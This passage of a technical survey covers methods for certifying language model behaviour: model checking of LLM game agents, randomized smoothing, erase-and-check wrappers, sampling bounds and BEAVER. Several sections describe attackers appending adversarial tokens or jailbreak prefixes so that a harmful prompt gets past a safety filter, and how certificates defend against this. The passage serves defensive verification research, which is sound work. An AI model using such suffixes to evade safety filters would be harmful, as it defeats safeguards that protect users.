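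Bouri and colleagues also plot synonyms of "fantastic" in two dimensions and describe those inside a circle as safe replacements. But vectors that look close in two dimensions can be far apart in the full space. A synonym that appears 0.5 away is 1.3 away if it also differs by 1.2 in the dimensions the plot leaves out.

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) describes training language classifiers to reduce a bound on how much their outputs vary with their inputs. It reports that interval methods become much less effective once more than two words can change.

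*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested a synthetic transformer with four layers and a 32-dimensional input. Passing enclosures from one layer to the next failed in every multi-layer test. The paper instead approximates all the lower layers by a single linear function around the original input and estimates the approximation error from 30 nearby points.

The method only estimates robustness because there is no proven limit on its largest error. A 32-dimensional box has more than 4 billion corners, and 30 samples can easily miss that error. On one type of query, the results stayed within 7.5 percentage points of those from a search for counterexamples.

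### Exhaustive checks of language models

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb avoid loose bounds by running the model. In one of their three games, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice to reach a frisbee without falling into the water. A program describes the agent's position in a prompt, and the language model outputs a direction. Fixed random seeds ensure that the same prompt always gets the same output. The program records the positions that this move can lead to, then repeats the process for each new position until no more appear. The Storm model checker then calculates the exact probability that the agent ever falls in.

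The other two games involve driving a taxi without running out of fuel and trading stocks without going bankrupt. The table gives the number of states each model reached, then the total time to run the model and check the property.

| Model | Taxi | Ice grid | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 6 states, 34 s | 17 states, 4.2 hours | Not finished after 5 hours |
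| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 11 states, 13 s | 17 states, 13 s | 691 states, 678 s |
| Gemma 3n (e4b version) | 11 states, 7 s | 17 states, 3 s | 48 states, 10 s |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 11 states, 21 s | 17 states, 14 s | 94 states, 133 s |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 11 states, 5 s | 4 states, 0.5 s | 48 states, 8 s |

Running the language model took most of the time. DeepSeek-R1 is the smallest of the five models but was by far the slowest, probably because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the ice grid, it took about 15 minutes per state.

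Four of the models fell into the water with a probability of 96% to 98%, compared with 18% for an agent trained by reinforcement learning on the game itself. A proof that an agent avoids a bad event does not show that it completes its task. Mistral never fell in, but it reached only four positions and never got to the frisbee, which is at least six moves from the start.

These checks concern safety, but the same procedure could prove two-run invariance. Suppose each prompt has two versions that differ only in a user attribute, and the program runs the model on both at every state it reaches. If the two actions always match, both versions of the agent move through the same states, so the program can skip any state that neither can reach. For Llama's 691 states in the stock market game, this would take 1,382 runs, or about 23 minutes at the measured speed.

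The result would apply to the whole combination of prompt wording, model, seeds and the program that turns replies into actions. That program can substitute a default action when it cannot interpret a reply, so two different invalid replies might count as a match.

The sets are small because the games are small and the models ran on a single ordinary computer. By the earlier estimate, one accelerator could check an 8-billion-parameter model on 19.5 million prompts in 43 hours if the answer is a single token. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues covered a similar number of sequences, 16.8 million, but with a one-layer model.

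### How to read a claimed certificate

A few questions help to establish what a published certificate guarantees:

- **Is every step a proven bound?** An error estimated from samples, or a gradient measured at one point, makes the final result an estimate too.
- **Does it cover the whole network?** Ataei bounds single attention heads of GPT-2 small, and Somani verifies a small circuit. Neither result guarantees the full model's answer.
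- **Was the model trained to be verifiable?** Special training makes certification much easier, but the certificate does not carry over to a model already in use.
- **Is the normalization standard?** Shi and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, left out the division by the spread of a vector's entries, so their certificates do not apply to ordinary transformers.
- **Does it cover actual words or only a radius?** A radius guarantees a substitution only if the new word's vector lies within it. The distance must use all the coordinates and the same definition of distance as the proof.
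- **What share of which inputs passed?** Twenty sentences from the training data say little about new ones. It also matters whether the share counts only correct answers or all stable ones, and whether the failures include real counterexamples.
- **How many real inputs does it cover?** If there are only a few thousand, running them all is usually simpler and settles every case.

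## Weaker guarantees obtained for billion-parameter models

None of the methods described so far can certify the twenty-word version of the running example for a model with 8 billion parameters. Other methods give guarantees for models of that size and larger because they only run the model or analyze a small part of it. Each proves something weaker than two-run invariance of the original model over the whole perturbation set.

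| Method | What the guarantee applies to | What it promises | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting over randomly altered inputs | The voting system | The same answer after a limited number of word changes, with a stated confidence | About 1,000 or more per input |
| Checking shortened versions of an input | The wrapper around the model | A flagged prompt stays flagged after insertions | 21 for a 20-token suffix, far more for scattered insertions |
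| Random sampling of inputs or pairs | The original model | Few members of the set fail, with a stated confidence | A few hundred to a few thousand in total |
| Exploring the likeliest replies | The original model on one prompt | A range for the probability that a reply satisfies a rule | Up to 2,500 per prompt |
| Checking the final layer | The final layer | The right label for every vector in a region | Only those needed to build the region |

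### Voting over randomly altered inputs

*Randomized smoothing* builds a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier runs the existing model on many randomly altered copies of the prompt and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the system hides each token with probability $\beta$, and let $g(x)$ be the probability that the model answers "urgent" on an altered copy of $x$. If $x'$ differs from $x$ in $d$ tokens, all $d$ are hidden with probability $\beta^d$. The altered copies of $x$ and $x'$ are then identical, so the model gives both the same answer. The two probabilities can therefore differ only through the remaining cases:

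$$g(x')\;\ge\;g(x)-(1-\beta^d).$$

The vote cannot change while the right-hand side is above ½. If $\beta=0.9$ and $g(x)=0.95$, the bound is 0.54 for five changed tokens and 0.48 for six, so the *certified radius* is five. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it holds for a model of any size.

A large radius requires hiding most of the text. With $\beta=0.5$ and the same $g(x)$, the method cannot certify even one change. To cover all twenty variable words of the running example, $\beta$ would have to exceed 0.966 even if the vote were unanimous. The model would then see only about 7 of the prompt's 200 tokens, too few to base a recommendation on.

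There are too many altered copies to compute $g(x)$ exactly, so the system estimates it from a sample. If 1,000 random copies all get the answer "urgent", then $g(x)$ is at least $0.05^{1/1000}\approx0.997$ with 95% confidence. This confidence level applies to each text separately, so certificates for 2,000 texts could include 100 wrong ones on average.

Chen, Wei and colleagues applied this approach to detectors of harmful requests in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025). They replaced random tokens with other tokens instead of hiding them, which certifies at least as many changes. A detector built on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. One built on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41 when the changes were confined to a padded region representing an attacker's suffix. They also proved that no method can certify more if its only information about the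 model is the value of $g(x)$.

The guarantee applies only to the vote. The model described earlier makes an exception for exactly one of the 95 trillion combinations of wordings. Random hiding almost always destroys that combination, so the exception barely affects the vote. The vote's certificate is therefore valid even though the original model still answers that prompt differently.

Anyone who wants the guarantee must therefore deploy the voting system. At the speed assumed earlier, each request then takes 8 seconds for 1,000 runs, instead of 8 milliseconds for one. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) considers smoothed language models impractical for this reason.

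For word lists, a different alteration removes the problem of small radii. The system replaces every listed word, including "he" or "she", with a random draw from that word's own list. All prompts in the perturbation set then produce altered copies with the same probabilities, so $g$ is the same for all of them. The random replacement blinds the system to which listed words the prompt contained, and replacing each listed word with one standard wording would do the same in a single run.

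### CluCERT

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to certify more changes by keeping the altered texts meaningful. A language model first shortens the input to its most informative words. The method then replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms, groups the resulting texts by meaning, and counts the model's answers only for the largest group. It needs no access to the model's weights, so it can run on GPT-3.5.

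They tested it on 2,000 examples from each of three datasets, with 1,000 altered texts per example and a 95% confidence level. The table gives the average number of changed words each method certified.

| Dataset | Hiding words (RanMASK) | Refilling hidden words with a language model (SelfDenoise) | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| News items (AG News) | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
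| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

CluCERT was about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise, mainly because it takes synonyms from a dictionary and from similar word vectors instead of prompting a language model for them.

These radii depend on assumptions that the plain hiding argument does not need. Let $n$ be the number of words in the shortened text, $s$ the number that the method leaves unaltered, and $t$ the number of words an attacker changes. CluCERT certifies $t$ changes if the winning answer's share of the vote exceeds every rival's by more than

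$$2\gamma\left(1-\binom{n-t}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}\right),$$

after allowing for sampling error. The expression in parentheses is the chance that at least one changed word remains visible. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, represents how reliably the replacements preserve meaning, and the algorithm takes it as an input.

The radius depends heavily on $\gamma$. For a ten-word text with two words left unaltered and a unanimous vote from 1,000 altered copies, $\gamma=1$ gives a radius of two, while $\gamma=0.5$ gives a radius of eight for the same model. Hiding a word removes all information about it, but a synonym still reveals roughly what the original word was, so the altered copies of two different texts may not match.

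The grouping step also conflicts with the confidence interval's assumption that samples are independent, because whether one text's vote counts depends on which group is largest. The radius counts changes to the shortened text, so it does not cover changes to the original that could lead the language model to keep different words.

### Wrappers that check shortened versions

A safety filter labels prompts as harmful or safe, and an attacker may add text to a harmful prompt until the filter labels it safe. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) adds a wrapper called erase-and-check, which removes up to $d$ tokens from the prompt in every permitted way. It runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and reports "harmful" if the filter flags any of them.

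If the filter flags the original prompt and someone adds at most $d$ tokens in a permitted way, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt, which the filter flags. The wrapper must then report the lengthened prompt as harmful. Unlike smoothing, this method needs no random sampling if the filter is deterministic.

The number of checks depends on where the added tokens can appear. The table assumes 8 milliseconds per check and a 220-token prompt, in which up to 20 of the tokens may be added ones.

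| Permitted additions | Growth with prompt length $n$ | Checks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | $d$ | 21 | 0.2 seconds |
| One block anywhere | $nd$ | About 4,200 | 34 seconds |
| Two blocks of up to 20 tokens each | $(nd)^2$ | About 8 million | 18 hours |
| Scattered anywhere | $n^d$ | About $10^{28}$ | About $10^{18}$ years |

The share of harmful prompts that the wrapper certifiably catches is at least the filter's accuracy on unmodified harmful prompts. That accuracy was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task. Longer additions do not lower these figures, but they require more checks, and each check could flag a safe prompt by mistake. With up to 20 tokens removed from the end, the Llama 2 version labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly.

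Erase-and-check does not guarantee two-run invariance, because adding text to a prompt can still change the wrapper's answer from "safe" to "harmful". Kumar and colleagues accept this because an attacker has little reason to get a safe prompt rejected. The wrapper also covers only insertions, so it gives no guarantee when "she" replaces "he".

A different wrapper would guarantee invariance for that swap by running the model on both the "he" and "she" versions of every request and returning the more urgent recommendation. Both versions lead to the same two runs and so to the same answer, whatever the rest of the prompt contains. This takes only two runs per request, but the wrapper must recognize every word that expresses the attribute, and the model inside it may still treat men and women differently.

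### Sampling the perturbation set

Statistical certificates apply to the original model but cover nearly every member of the perturbation set instead of every member. If a fraction $p$ of the set fails, the probability that $n$ independent random draws all pass is $(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.001$ and $n=4{,}603$, this is just under 1%, so 4,603 draws without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

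The sample size does not depend on the size of the set, so 37 seconds of computation is enough even for the twenty-word prompt, whose $5^{20}$ variants would take 24,000 years to enumerate. But up to 0.1% of those variants, nearly a hundred billion, could still get a different answer.

| Failure rate ruled out with 99% confidence | Runs without a failure | Time on one accelerator | Failing prompts still possible among $5^{20}$ |
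|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 4 seconds | $10^{12}$ |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 37 seconds | $10^{11}$ |
| 0.01% | 46,050 | 6 minutes | $10^{10}$ |
| One in a million | 4.6 million | 10 hours | $10^{8}$ |

These figures are for the anchored property. The open-pair property needs two runs per draw, which doubles the time.

Sampling is especially likely to miss failures caused by rare combinations. If the model fails only when six of the twenty words have particular wordings, it fails on about 6 billion prompts. A sample of 4,603 has a three in four chance of containing none of them.

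The Clopper–Pearson method extends the calculation to samples that contain failures, so it is useful even for a model that clearly lacks two-run invariance. It finds all the failure rates under which the observed count would not be too surprising. If Yang and colleagues' 919 exam questions were a random sample from a larger collection, the 14.9% of answers that changed would imply a rate of about 13% to 17% in that collection, with 95% confidence.

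Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, apply this method to prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. Their tool, LLMCert-B, adds the same random prefix to each prompt in a fixed set and runs the model on each one. A bias detector then compares the replies. After repeating this with many prefixes, the tool calculates a range for the probability that a new random prefix leads to unbiased replies.

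If the detector only checks whether the answers match, this is the probability that two-run invariance holds for a random set of prompts. LLMCert-B works on closed models because it uses only their replies. The prefixes can be random tokens or mixtures of known *jailbreaks*, which are texts that get around a model's safety training. If the tool has access to the model's embeddings, the prefixes can also be slightly altered embedding vectors of a jailbreak.

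Chaudhary and colleagues stress that these certificates describe average behaviour. A user or attacker who chooses prefixes differently may see a very different failure rate. For open-ended replies, the result also depends on the bias detector, because replies with a kind of bias it misses count as unbiased.

Published sample sizes are often smaller than those in the table. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language model systems, uses 200 samples for one task and 1,000 for another, both at 95% confidence. If no sample failed, the usual two-sided interval would put the failure rate below about 1.8% and 0.4%, respectively. At 99% confidence, this interval would require 5,296 samples instead of 4,603 to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%.

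Testing several versions and keeping the best one requires another correction, because one of them may pass by luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies limits on how many attacks a filter misses under each of $N$ candidate prompts. It divides the permitted chance of error by $N$ so that all the limits hold at once. For 100 candidates, this would raise the 4,603 runs to 9,206 per candidate. The model and prompt also cannot be tuned on the certification sample, because the calculation assumes those examples are new.

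### Bounds on the replies to one prompt

Deployed models often choose each token at random according to its probability, so one prompt can produce many replies. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model's reply to a fixed prompt is harmful. When an event is rare, sampling often shows only that it is rare. In one of the paper's examples, no sampled reply was harmful at a temperature of 0.7, but four were at 1.0, which makes unlikely tokens more common.

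One method searches for harmful replies, using the model's internal vectors to guide the search. The model gives the exact probability of each reply found, and the sum of these probabilities is a lower bound on the total probability of a harmful reply. This bound holds with certainty, even if the vectors guide the search poorly. Because it is only a lower bound, it can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

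*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes upper and lower bounds. It builds a tree of possible replies. At each step, it takes the most probable unfinished reply and runs the model once to get the probability of every next token. When a reply is complete, a program called an oracle checks whether it satisfies the required property.

Suppose the replies found so far to satisfy the property have a total probability of 0.62, those found to violate it 0.25, and the unresolved ones 0.13. The true probability of satisfying the property then lies between 0.62 and 0.75. Each further step can only narrow this range. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that expanding the most probable reply first resolves all replies above any chosen probability in the fewest possible runs.

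Five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters were tested for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, with 300 prompts per task. Replies could be up to 16 tokens long for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. The limits were 500 and 2,500 runs per prompt. A prompt counted as safe if acceptable replies had at least 90% of the probability, and as risky if they had less.

For toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did, with 4.4 times fewer runs. For insecure code, it left 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model. Verifying one prompt took about two minutes, but BEAVER finished all 300 in under 25 minutes by processing 32 at once on one graphics processor, or two for the largest model.

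BEAVER covers one prompt at a time, but two-run invariance concerns a pair. Running it on both the "he" and "she" prompts gives a range for each prompt's probability of an acceptable reply, which limits how far the two probabilities can differ. But even if both probabilities are 90%, two independent replies can differ in acceptability 18% of the time. Two acceptable replies may also give different recommendations.

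The number of contexts is also an obstacle, since the ten-word example contains 19.5 million prompts, which would take about three years at 5 seconds each. If the answer is the top-scoring next token, BEAVER is unnecessary because a single run of the model gives the exact answer. BEAVER is more useful for short, randomly sampled replies and a few important prompts. It also requires the model's full token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

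Wadhwa and colleagues also combined BEAVER with sampling. They drew 300 prompts at random from a large collection of adversarial contexts, classified each with BEAVER, and applied the Clopper–Pearson method to the counts. For email addresses, at least 42% of the contexts were risky for every model, with 95% confidence. The same approach could estimate how often swapping an attribute changes the probability of a reply by more than some tolerance, but it would again not rule out exceptions.

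### Certificates for the final layer alone

In many classifiers built from language models, a small final layer turns the model's last vector into a score, and this layer is easy to verify. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) verified this layer for three filters of harmful text, which they had trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

They ran each filter on 10,000 toxic texts and enclosed the resulting vectors in boxes. The final layer computes $w\cdot x+b$ and converts it to a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more harmful. For a single linear layer, the interval formula given earlier yields the exact lowest value of $w\cdot x+b$ over a box, which takes a few thousand multiplications for a vector of 4,096 numbers. If the score for that lowest value is above the filter's threshold, the filter labels every vector in the box as harmful.

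Every configuration failed this test for all three filters. The boxes were only part of the reason. Some of the toxic texts used to build them scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, and a box that contains a misclassified text cannot pass.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the vectors and calculated how much of their probability lay above the usual threshold. That share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures describe the fitted distributions, which may not match the vectors of real prompts. The Llama filter, for instance, caught all 100 harmful texts in a separate test, although the threshold was chosen using those same texts.

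The embedding gap reappears here, since a single box around the Llama vectors contained only 23% of new toxic texts. Even a successful certificate would not have covered the other 77%, because the final layer may give any score to a prompt outside the box.

Using such a certificate for two-run invariance requires showing that both prompts in a pair produce vectors inside a certified region. Running the model shows this for a single pair, but it also reveals both answers, which makes the certificate unnecessary. For a large set of pairs, one would have to prove where the vectors can end up after all the preceding layers, and sound bounds cannot yet do this for models of this size.
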